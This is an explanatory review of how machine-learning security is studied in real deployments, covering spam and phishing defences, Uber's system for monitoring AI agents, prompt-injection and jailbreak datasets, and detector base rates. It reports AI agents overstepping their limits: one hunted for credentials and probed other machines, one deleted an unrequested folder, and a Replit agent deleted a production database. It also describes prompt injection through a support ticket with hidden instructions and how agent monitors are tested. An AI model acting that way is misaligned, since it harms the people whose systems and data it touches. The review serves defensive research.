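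Some academic attacks look practical even when their costs are counted. Two of the 88 papers calculated that the queries needed to steal a model from a commercial service would cost only a few dollars. Another team fooled object detectors with projected light, in some cases using projectors that cost only a few hundred dollars. However, these figures leave out labour. If a specialist needs two weeks to prepare the model theft, the wages will far exceed the cost of the queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the papers tried to measure cost in some way but often ignored people's time and expertise. They suggest estimating working time from the dated record of changes that programmers keep with their code, though they admit this is imperfect.

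Neither side can make these calculations alone. The researcher who built an attack knows how long it took, while the company knows what it would lose and what other defences the attacker would meet. They could exchange these estimates without sharing any production data. The gain to the attacker would remain uncertain, and the method works poorly for attackers who do not want money. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers who study attacks by governments to state that they assume very large resources, so that readers can take this into account when judging the result.

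### Releasing code without fear of blame

About half of the 88 papers came without source code. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that some researchers keep their code private because they are afraid others will find mistakes in it. They want the field to adopt a "just culture", an idea from safety research in which people expect mistakes, look for the causes and learn from them. In a blame culture, people are punished for mistakes, so they have a reason to hide them.

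Their main example is DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that its developers presented in 2019. Another researcher later showed that its evaluation was flawed, and found some of the flaws because the developers had released the code. The DeepSec paper stayed in the conference proceedings, and other researchers learned from the errors. If the developers had kept the code private, people might still be relying on the flawed results.

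A survey by Arp and colleagues gives some support to this view. They contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed, promising anonymity, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the pitfalls. Researchers can evidently admit mistakes when it does not harm their reputations, although those who resented the criticism may not have answered.

Nobody has shown that fear of criticism is the main reason researchers withhold code. The share of papers with code grew rapidly between 2019 and 2021, and researchers seem unlikely to have become so much less afraid in two years. Some also have good reasons to withhold material, similar to companies' reasons for keeping production data private.

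Apruzzese and colleagues suggest several partial measures for research that uses private company data. Researchers can describe the model well enough for others to rebuild it, and test it on a similar public dataset as well as the private one. They can also publish general properties of the private data, such as how often different values occur, and either release the attacks found in the data or describe them closely enough for others to imitate. Outsiders could then check much of the work, but not the result on the private data, which is usually the one readers care about most.

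### Preparing for the worst attacker

Many researchers would object to ranking attacks by how likely they are. Security engineers have long held that a system should be secure even if attackers know how it works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Arp and colleagues apply this rule to ML by recommending tests against attackers who know everything about the system and adapt to its defence. They also list failing to consider attacks on the ML itself as one of their ten pitfalls.

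There are good reasons for this. Secrets leak, employees change jobs and some companies publish their models. Attackers can also learn a lot without inside knowledge. One of the 88 papers studied attacks that reveal whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, and found that attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. Earlier estimates of the gap were much larger. Attacks also get easier to carry out over time. A technique that takes an expert weeks to develop may later become a free tool, while a company may need years to replace an insecure design.

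Apruzzese and colleagues accept most of this. They say it is appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but reply that companies have limited budgets and must deal with the most likely threats first. They also object when reviewers reject a paper only because its defence assumes a weaker attacker.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues said it is reasonable to study defences for systems whose attackers can only send queries. The reviewer distinguished these from defences that work only because attackers do not know they exist, which will fail as soon as attackers find out. Apruzzese and colleagues, who print the comment with their reply, agreed but said that a defence against a likely attacker can be valuable even if a stronger attacker could beat it.

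A company learns more from a worst-case test when its system passes than when it fails. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything and has every capability a real attacker might have will also hold against weaker ones. A failure shows only that some attacker could succeed, so someone must repeat the test with realistic limits to find out whether the attackers the company actually faces could do so.

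Some researchers already study attackers with limited knowledge. In one of the 88 papers, the attackers could alter network traffic only as it passed, without knowing which data would come next. In another, researchers tested a website-fingerprinting system first against attackers who did not know it existed, then against attackers who knew progressively more about it. The least informed attackers failed, as expected. A company can use such a series of results to see how much attackers would have to know before its own system became vulnerable, and what it would gain by keeping certain details private.

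### Why unused defences may still be good

Wang, Li and Tian treat the 21 products as a natural experiment. They argue that the companies must have learned that human involvement is more reliable, because many companies worked separately and all of them chose it, while none used intent anchoring. But the companies may have had other reasons. Approval prompts are easy to build, competitors copy each other's features, and a vendor may prefer to leave a risky decision to the customer.

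Timing is another explanation. All five papers on intent anchoring date from 2025 or 2026, and the survey of products ended in April 2026. A company would have had a matter of months to notice the research, build a version that worked with its product and test it. The survey also relied on public documents, incident reports and company blogs, and Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge that products may contain undisclosed mechanisms.

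Wang, Li and Tian also considered why companies had ignored the two mechanisms. Trust labelling can take a lot of effort, but companies have not adopted the easier versions either, and intent anchoring takes no effort from the user. They suggest that customers do not value protection they cannot see, and that an agent which refuses a request for no obvious reason is more annoying than one that asks for permission. They tested neither explanation. Both concern how a product sells and how people use it, so even a defence that stopped every attack could fail for these reasons.

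Wide use does not show that a defence works. Wang, Li and Tian describe the popular mechanisms as badly flawed. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. The agent's scope setting, the most common mechanism in their survey, was too broad.

Research can also be useful without anyone deploying it. An engineer who reads a paper of the kind Biggio defended in the Twitter exchange may avoid an insecure design, and a count of deployed defences would not include that decision.

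None of this shows that the unused defences are good. RTBAS, for example, asks the user for approval only when an action looks risky. In its developers' experiments, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, yet none of the 21 products had adopted it. The experiments could not show whether users would read the remaining approval requests carefully or how often RTBAS would make mistakes on real tasks. A vendor could find out by giving RTBAS to some of its users and comparing their approvals, complaints and security incidents with those of other users.

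## Studies carried out inside companies' deployed systems

A few companies have described the defences they run or let researchers search their logs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al.) includes two such cases, one from Facebook and one from a security company that detects phishing pages. In 2026 Uber published a longer account of a system that monitors its employees' AI agents.

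### Facebook's defence against spam

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook, with text that tempts people to click a link. Most papers on evading spam detectors assume that a single classifier examines the post, and that the spammer can see whether it was blocked, alter the image and try again as often as necessary.

Facebook's real defence has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company, Meta. The spammer must get past all of them:

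1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a program is performing the action. This applies to reading pages as well as posting, with or without an account. It also blocks the usual way of attacking a model from outside, because sending hundreds of test inputs in a short time is a sign of automation.
2. **Access.** Nobody can post without an account or similar permission, so Facebook checks whether the poster obtained it legitimately. Most abuse comes from fake accounts or ones stolen from real users.
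3. **Activity.** Facebook looks at how the account behaves, including how fast it acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users.
4. **Application.** Only at this point do models examine the content for things like nudity, hate speech or gun sales.

The layers also share information. If a detector flags an account as possibly fake, Facebook can reduce how often the account may act. A separate step then chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

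A simple calculation shows how much a test of the classifier alone can mislead. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that a post gets past each layer, given that it got past the ones before. The chance that it gets through the whole system is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

An adversarial image that always fools the content classifier must still get past the system's other three layers of spam defense. If each of those layers stops 90% of the spam that reaches it, one post in a thousand gets through, although a test of the classifier alone would show a 100% success rate for the attack.

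One reviewer of the paper doubted that the activity layer could work, since millions of ordinary users upload images just as spammers do. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that very few people buy fake Ray-Bans, so a professional spammer has to post far more than ordinary users do to make money. They accept that the layer will miss a patient spammer who imitates a normal user, but they expect such spammers to be rare because the method takes a lot of effort for little return.

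The research on content classifiers is still relevant to a different kind of user, one who types hate speech by hand from a real account at a normal pace. The first three layers have little to detect in this case, so the content classifier is almost the only defence, and a paper about fooling it describes the situation fairly well. Without a description of the system, outsiders could not have known which of their threat models fitted which kind of abuse.

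The description contains no figures for how much each layer stops, so nobody outside Meta can replace the example's 90% with the actual figure. Apruzzese and colleagues also warn that a complicated system is not necessarily secure.

### A month of doubtful phishing pages

For their other case, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a security company's logs for adversarial examples. The company's detector uses several image classifiers to decide whether a web page is phishing, or imitating a real site to steal passwords or other details. One classifier identifies logos, for example, and another detects forms. The company blocks or allows each page based on the detector's score. If the score is inconclusive, an analyst reviews the page, and the company uses the verdict to improve the detector.

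The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers limited their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most often and started with 9,174 pages for which the detector's results were uncertain. Two researchers independently reviewed screenshots to judge whether each page could be an adversarial example, then met to settle disagreements. They stopped at 100 candidates, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. The rejected pages had produced uncertain results for other reasons, such as a new logo that was not in the detector's training data.

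They then worked out what had been done to each of the 100 pages.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using several forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
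| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. One page asked for a "Passwrd". None of these tactics requires computing a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers did so. An attacker could have blurred a logo based on a calculation or a guess, and only the attacker could confirm which.

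The study also has a serious limitation, because all 100 pages came from the group that the detector could not classify with confidence. The detector confidently passed any phishing page that fooled it completely, so no analyst saw those pages and the sample contains only tricks that partly worked. This particularly weakens the conclusion about gradients, because an attacker with a good copy of the detector could keep adjusting a page until the detector misclassified it with high confidence. Looking at screenshots may also favour tricks that people can see, while many published adversarial examples are meant to be invisible.

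The company could check a random sample of the pages it passed, but it would need a large one. Suppose it passed 300,000 pages that month, and analysts checked 4,600 of them and found no phishing. A standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible share of missed phishing pages, with 95% confidence, at about

3 / 4,600 ≈ 0.065%

That is nearly 200 of the 300,000 pages, about as many evasions as the researchers would have found in all 9,174 doubtful pages at the same rate. A check that takes less work would be to wait until customers or other companies report phishing pages, then look up the detector's scores for those pages, which only the company has.

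### How Uber monitors its AI agents

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a system that Uber had run for more than ten months. Nine of the twelve authors worked only at Uber. Of the other three, Chenning Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Justin Xu of Oxford took part as Uber interns, and Mohammad Alizadeh is at MIT. Wan and colleagues had recommended internships as one way to give researchers access.

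Uber's employees use agents that write code and operate other software. The agents connect to that software through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Ordinary security software on a laptop records that an agent wrote a file or contacted a website, but not what the user asked the agent to do. For example, an agent asked to summarize a support ticket might read the user's login keys and send data to an outside address. Comparing those actions with the request makes the problem obvious.

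ADR has three parts:

- **The sensor** reads the logs that coding agents leave on employees' computers. From these it reconstructs each session, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the results. It runs once an hour and takes about a fifth of a second.
- **The detector** works in two tiers. A quick check by OpenAI's GPT-4o dismisses sessions that are clearly harmless. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest, and it can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and consult company policies.
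- **The explorer** attacks the system before deployment. One agent invents variants of known attacks, another tries them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the most useful ones to the information that the detector consults.

The explorer ranks each attack by a score:

F = ε × σ × τ^α

Here ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it looks and τ is how much damage it could do. The team set α to 1.2, which gives extra weight to damage. Because the terms are multiplied, an attack scores close to zero if it makes no progress or looks obviously malicious. The search keeps the best attacks and generates new variants from them. The team made sure that the share of attacks kept, multiplied by the number of variants per kept attack, was below one, so the pool shrinks each round and the search eventually ends.

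### Uber's benchmark and its real alerts

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 302 tasks and 133 MCP servers. Forty-two of the tasks contain an attack or a breach of company policy, and the other 260 are harmless. They compared ADR with Meta's LlamaFirewall and two detectors from research papers, GuardAgent and ALRPHFS.

| Detector | Attacks detected (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task |
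|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

ADR detected two thirds of the attacks. It detected all nine attempts to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five attacks that abused an agent's permissions.

The comparison probably favours ADR, because the same team designed the detector and the test. ADR's lead was smaller on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark built by other researchers. ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, and each raised three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks.

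The team also removed parts of ADR to see what each contributed. Without the quick check, detection rose from 67% to about 81%, but there were two false alarms and the cost rose 29%. The quick check was supposed to pass on anything suspicious, but it was evidently dismissing real attacks. Without access to source code, detection fell to 57%. Removing the company policies made almost no difference, which is surprising because they were among the most company-specific information.

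There were no false alarms in 260 tasks, but by the rule used for the phishing pages, the true rate could be as high as 3/260, or about 1.2%. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 agent sessions Uber had each day at the time would produce over 100 false alarms daily.

Of the alerts Uber's analysts reviewed, 49% were false, 34% were real problems and 17% came from harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues explain that many of the false alarms were cautious referrals of long, complicated sessions, and that they did not intend the benchmark to match how often each kind of incident occurs. They give only percentages, so readers cannot work out how many false alarms there were per session. The share of real attacks ADR caught at Uber is also unknown, because nobody knows how many it missed.

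Part of the difference arises because attacks make up 14% of the benchmark but are extremely rare among real sessions. A company that chose ADR for its benchmark score would still need analysts to sort through the alerts.

### What Uber found

The most common real problem was exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. ADR found hundreds of serious cases in which credentials had left the company by accident. Analysts could not handle them all, and the credentials had often already leaked by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a filter that checks prompts before they reach the agent. It looks for text with the pattern or randomness of a secret, without using a language model.

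The filter flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real. This gives a precision of

206 / (206 + 6) = 97.2%

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It doesn't measure how many secrets the filter missed, but *It’s 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, a news article about the system, reported that Uber had blocked 97.2% of secrets.

In slides for the conference talk on *ADR*, Hu (2026) called prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production" and recommended no action for now. Hu credits the companies that build the models with investing heavily in preventing it. Attacks through software packages and add-ons for agents were becoming more common. Li and colleagues describe ADR detecting a multi-stage prompt injection, which was a re-enactment of a published attack. In that attack, a malicious email created a support ticket with hidden instructions for a coding agent.

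Hu's finding may not apply to every company. Uber counted the attacks with its own detector, ADR, so the count excludes any that ADR missed. Most of the agents it monitored worked for employees, and agents that answer messages from the public are easier for attackers to reach. Still, ADR did well on the public prompt injection benchmark, so it probably would have detected such attacks if they were common.

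Many of Uber's problems involved no attacker, so a threat model that begins with a hostile person would leave them out. When a login certificate expired, one agent searched for credentials when it should have asked the user to log in again. It found login keys and began exploring other machines, which set off security alerts. Another agent was told to delete a folder and also deleted one with a similar name.

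Hu also reports that some employees approved more than 50 actions in a session, and that many turned off approval and ran agents without isolation. Wang, Li and Tian had warned that users tire of approval prompts, and Uber's records show this happening while the company was watching for it.

### What Uber released

Uber's public code repository, *ADR*, contains the sensor, detector and benchmark, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Uber did not release the explorer or the part that blocks unsafe actions, so outsiders cannot check the filter's 97.2% precision. The repository lists 303 benchmark tasks, one more than the paper does.

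Li and colleagues adapted some of the test's tasks from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 write new harmless ones. They based the attacks on published incidents, other benchmarks and what Uber had learned from its own deployment. The repository uses fake credentials and simulated environments. Researchers therefore received a test shaped by Uber's experience, but not the sessions or analysts' verdicts from that deployment. State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) exaggerates when it describes the tasks as drawn from real production data.

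Reports of ADR's scale in August 2026 disagree. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* and Hu's slides both give more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 endpoints, which are mostly employees' computers. State of AI quotes Uber's chief technology officer as saying there were more than 50,000 sessions a day. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, but counts only those run by engineers. The sources may be counting different things or using figures from different dates.

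All of these are well above the paper's scale of 10,000 sessions a day on about 7,200 computers. The finding that 49% of alerts were false dates from that earlier period. At 200,000 sessions a day, analysts would receive 20 times as many alerts if nothing else changed, so Uber has probably had to adjust the system since.

### Attacks on AI infrastructure in 2026

Security companies also see attacks on their customers' AI systems. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins, each involving a different piece of software that connects AI models to data or other programs.

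The first target was LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. A gateway is valuable to an intruder because it holds the keys to the company's accounts with model providers. Microsoft believes the intruders got in through known flaws in a gateway exposed to the internet. They copied its keys and passwords, then used one of them to open its database and take more. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' mining software and left themselves a way back in.

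At RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents, the intruders planted code that copied the key whenever someone set up a new model, but they did not mine cryptocurrency. At Kestra, which runs automated tasks, they probably bypassed the login and created a task that searched for secrets and mined cryptocurrency.

Microsoft had detailed records but could not determine which flaw the intruders had used to run code in RAGFlow. Its monitoring recorded which programs started and what they connected to, but not what happened inside a single program, where the flaw lay. Access to production data doesn't help researchers study events that the monitoring wasn't designed to record.

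Other evidence suggests that such break-ins are easy. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. In October 2026 an attacker put password-stealing code into LiteLLM itself, using a key that its developers had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that users downloaded the altered version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The attacker was soon testing which AI models stolen cloud accounts could use.

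Researchers can observe attackers without access to any company's systems by running honeypots, which are decoys set up only to attract attacks. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on decoy AI services around the world. Attackers exploited a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its publication. Some also used hijacked AI services to run agents that attacked other organisations. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what Wiz observed on decoys it ran for 90 days, including stolen credentials, attacks on MCP servers and attempts at prompt injection.

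Honeypots also produce a biased sample, because they mostly attract people who scan the internet for anything vulnerable. They are likely to miss an attacker who wants a particular bank's fraud model, since that attacker has no reason to interact with a decoy.

### Do real attackers compute gradients now?

The attacks of 2026 seem to support the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. In Microsoft's three cases, the intruders wanted keys and computing power, and got them by breaking into ordinary software, without needing to make a model misjudge anything. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes another hijacked gateway, which the security company Darktrace discovered in June, and calls the abuse itself ordinary.

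These investigations were unlikely to find gradient attacks. Microsoft's monitoring recorded programs, files and network connections, and an adversarial image would have looked like any other upload. An attacker can also get into a gateway with a default password without using an adversarial example. The best places to look for adversarial examples are the records of systems that attackers have to fool, such as spam filters, malware detectors and identity checks. The phishing study is the only one here that searched such records, and it left out the pages that completely fooled the detector.

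Prompt injection also makes the question less useful than it was in 2022. Like an adversarial example, a prompt injection attacks the model itself, but writing one takes no mathematics. A company would therefore be wrong to conclude from the slogan that attackers ignore its models.

AI coding tools may also be changing how much effort attacks take, since they can do some of the work that used to require a specialist. The Wiz researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM for flaws. Microsoft noticed that several of the intruders' programs had features common in AI-generated code, such as careful error handling and explanatory comments, though it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs. If agents can also prepare gradient attacks, those will take less effort, but so will simple attacks, so attackers may still prefer the simple ones.

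The evidence shows only that, where investigators have looked, attackers have mostly used simple methods, often successfully. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Apruzzese and colleagues also qualify the title at the end of their paper, writing that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can yet prove it.

### The limits of studying one company

Facebook can judge a spammer by an account's history, but a company that scans email attachments may know nothing about the sender. Uber's results also depend on its rules. Uber blocked OpenClaw, an AI agent, and requires a security review before employees can use any new agent. Prompt injection might be more common at a company without such rules. Uber's paper covers agents on company MacBooks, mostly coding tools, and its findings may not apply to a hospital or a bank.

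More studies of the same kind would help only if companies measured the same things. Uber counts alerts that analysts judged to be real, the phishing study counts suspicious pages among doubtful ones, and Zenity counts attempts on decoys. These counts cannot be converted into one another, so nobody can use them to compare how often companies face attacks.

Outsiders can repeat only parts of these studies. Apruzzese and colleagues published their 100 phishing pages, so others can check how the team classified the tricks. Outsiders can't check the roughly 4,500 pages the team rejected, or run the detector. Anyone can run ADR on its benchmark, as long as the same versions of its two language models remain available. But Uber lets only its security staff see the session records, which it keeps for 13 months. This protects employees' privacy but prevents independent researchers from reviewing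 the analysts' verdicts.

Companies also choose what to publish, and a contract may give them the right to review a paper first. Uber's paper was fairly open about its weaknesses, including the missed attacks and the false alerts. The chief technology officer's announcement disclosed less, and State of AI points out that it left out the 67% detection rate.

A company whose defence failed has less reason to write a paper at all. Suppose 20 companies each test a defence that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an apparent improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them sees a success is

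1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If only successful companies publish, readers will probably never learn about the failures. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering a trial before it begins, so others can notice when its results do not appear.

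## Datasets drawn from production and how well results carry over

Uber released a benchmark, ADR-Bench, but kept its employees' agent sessions private. Other organisations release production-derived datasets, which contain records from real use or measurements of those records. Outsiders can then test a detector without requesting access. What they can learn depends on which records the organisation chose, how it labelled them and what it removed.

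### How such a dataset is built

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the team built a dataset of malicious and harmless files. The files came from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with about 70 antivirus products. Every day for 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, the team recorded files that had just been submitted for the first time. It then drew the same number of files from each week, half of them malicious, skipping any nearly identical to one already chosen from that week.

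Labelling took longer, because antivirus products can miss malware when it first appears. The team looked up every file again at least 90 days later and ensured that each apparently harmless one had been rescanned. It labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

Whoever releases the data must also remove personal and secret information. This is a bigger job for emails, chats and security logs than for programs, where the main obstacle is copyright. Anderson and Roth (2018) explain in *EMBER* that copyright often prevents people from sharing harmless programs, and that VirusTotal does not let its customers pass on the files they download. They also see a risk in offering live malware to people who might not know how to handle it safely.

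One solution is to release features instead of files. Features are measurements such as a file's size, the Windows functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. EMBER contains features and a unique fingerprint for each file, so a researcher with access to VirusTotal can look up the original. Features are enough to train a standard detector, but Harang and Rudd (2020) point out in *SOREL-20M* that realistic evasion is difficult to study with features alone. An attacker has to keep the altered program working, while a researcher who alters only the features may produce a combination that no working program could have.

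A dataset's licence determines what others may do with it. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merges public datasets of prompt injections, but only those under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the material.

Finally, datasets need maintenance. The code that computed EMBER's original features relied on old versions of another program, which became harder to install every year. Joyce and colleagues rewrote it and published their code for collecting and labelling data, so that others can build a newer dataset when theirs goes out of date, although doing so will still require access to VirusTotal.

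### Four malware datasets

Malware researchers have the longest record of releasing such data. The security company Endgame published the EMBER dataset in 2018. Hyrum Anderson, who gave the 2021 talk on the divide between research and practice, created it with Roth. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, and admitted that this made the dataset relatively "easy".

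Harang and Rudd wanted a dataset closer to what companies use. They noted that commercial detectors learn from tens or hundreds of millions of files, and that a basic detector already scored almost perfectly on EMBER. Their employer, Sophos, and another security company, ReversingLabs, released features for nearly 20 million files, along with 9.9 million actual malware files. The companies changed two fields in each malware file so that it would not run. They withheld the harmless programs because of possible intellectual property claims, so researchers can test new features on the malware but cannot measure how many false alarms those features would cause.

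In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues describe a direct partnership between the University of Illinois and the security company Blue Hexagon. Each month they randomly sampled malware from the company's internal database, and they chose harmless files to represent what the company saw in real traffic. The dataset is much smaller than SOREL-20M, but the company's threat team maintained the labels that group malware into families. EMBER's labels were assigned less carefully. One family name, "high", covers 8,417 files and apparently comes from "Malicious (High Confidence)" in VirusTotal reports.

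| Dataset | Released by | Files | Malware dates from | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Endgame | 1.1 million | 2017 | All original files |
| SOREL-20M | Sophos and ReversingLabs | Nearly 20 million | January 2017 to April 2019 | Harmless files |
| BODMAS | University of Illinois and Blue Hexagon | 134,435 | August 2019 to September 2020 | Harmless files |
| EMBER2024 | Booz Allen Hamilton, with EMBER's creators and others | 3.2 million | September 2023 to December 2024 | All original files |

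Researchers have used these datasets heavily. Joyce and colleagues report that more than 600 publications from over 350 institutions have cited the original EMBER paper. In a sample of these publications, 82% of affiliations were academic. About 36% of the citing papers dealt with defence, 18% with attacks, and 19% presented other benchmarks. EMBER therefore gave many outsiders material they could not have collected themselves. The citations do not show whether any company's detector improved as a result.

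### Chat logs and attacks on language models

Researchers can also collect production data by running their own service. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations between 25 language models and people at about 210,000 internet addresses. The researchers ran a free website from April to August 2023 where visitors could chat with one model or compare two, partly because commercial vendors rarely disclose what their users type. WildChat, another public collection, contains conversations with ChatGPT that people agreed to share in return for free access.

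Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in the dataset so that others could study them. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged about 5% of all conversations. The team counted a jailbreak attempt whenever the tool flagged something the user wrote, and a success whenever it flagged a reply. By this measure, 109 of 368 attempts on GPT-4 succeeded. The measure is crude because it counts an open request for an explicit story as an attempt, even if the user isn't trying to get around a safety rule.

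The team then chose 50 jailbreak conversations from real users to test other models. The jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 2 in 16% of cases and against Alpaca, which had no safety training, in 74%.

These users were not typical. Zheng and colleagues say most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reuses 777,453 of the English conversations, also describes these conversations as sessions in which people probed and compared models. A bank therefore could not use the 5% figure to estimate how many of its customers would send its chatbot something unsafe.

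The logs also contain little about prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or its user. Visitors to the website talked directly to a model, so there was no application, such as an email assistant, for a third party to hijack.

Few public datasets seem to contain real attacks on deployed language-model applications. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 different attack instructions from twenty datasets, but they describe the sources as benchmarks and public competitions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for prompt injection detectors, includes 8,423 attacks from one public dataset and only 802 from two others that it describes as drawn from real deployments.

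Even those 802 are a doubtful sample of real attacks. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) sorted public datasets by quality, following an evaluation by the security company HiddenLayer. They recommend the larger of the two sources, though they note that it mixes injections with role-playing jailbreaks, and advise caution with the smaller one, which focuses on politically biased prompts. They recommend against several other datasets because their labels are missing or unreliable.

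Many researchers therefore still write their own attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presents a dataset built from 12 templates for tasks such as summarising a document or drafting a reply. Researchers who write the examples know the correct label for each one and can include harmless sentences with words such as "ignore" and "override" that a crude detector would flag. Of the 811 attacks in the paper's test set, 488 are of types left out of the training data. But invented examples don't show which attacks a company will receive, or how often.

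Datasets from real operations are also scarce for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) identified 83 datasets for detecting attacks on these systems, of which only 13 (15.7%) came from real operations.

### Precision and the base rate

Most of these datasets contain far more attacks than a company would see, which inflates precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

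precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

In this formula, p is the base rate, TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. The top of the fraction counts correct alarms and the bottom counts all alarms. For example, a detector might catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision |
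|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

At a company where one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches about 90% of attacks can wrongly flag only about 0.009% of harmless inputs if half of its alarms are to be right. Measuring such a low rate takes a very large test set. EMBER's test set has 100,000 harmless files, on which this detector would raise about nine false alarms, too few to compare it reliably with another detector. The test set that Harang and Rudd recommend for SOREL-20M has 2.8 million harmless files, on which the same detector would raise about 255. For this reason, *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) uses SOREL-20M and the 2018 version of EMBER, the two largest malware datasets available at the time.

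The real base rate can be difficult to find. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) reports estimates that 6% to 18.8% of Android apps are malicious, with the lowest figure obtained through confidential emails with a large company. Prompt injections on the open web seem to be much rarer. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan that found just over 12,000 in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. If an assistant read pages at random, the detector in the table would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every injection it caught. Real assistants do not read pages at random, so they could encounter injections more or less often than this.

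A benchmark with an artificial mix can still be useful. TPR and FPR do not depend on the share of attacks, so a company can take them from a published test and put its own base rate into the formula. This works only if the attacks and harmless inputs in the test resemble the company's own. In *PIDS-Bench*, a language model paraphrased every harmless prompt. If the attacks were not paraphrased too, a detector could learn to recognise the paraphraser's style, much as DREBIN learned to recognise an app store.

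If a company released just one figure, the share of its inputs that turned out to be attacks, outsiders could estimate how many false alarms a published detector would cause at that company.

### Vulnerability detectors on real code

Wan and colleagues warn that detectors trained on synthetic code lose more than half of their performance in practice. The figure comes from *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), in which Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested four detectors of security flaws in source code. They collected code from Debian Linux and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and also used an existing dataset from two other open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu.

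The team first tested the detectors unchanged, then retrained them on part of the new code and tested them on the rest. It compared F1 scores, which are high only if a detector finds most flaws and raises few false alarms. On average, F1 fell by 73% without retraining and by 54% with it. The table gives the scores of three of the detectors on the Chromium and Debian code.

| Detector | F1 reported by its developers | F1 without retraining | F1 after retraining |
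|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Devign | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

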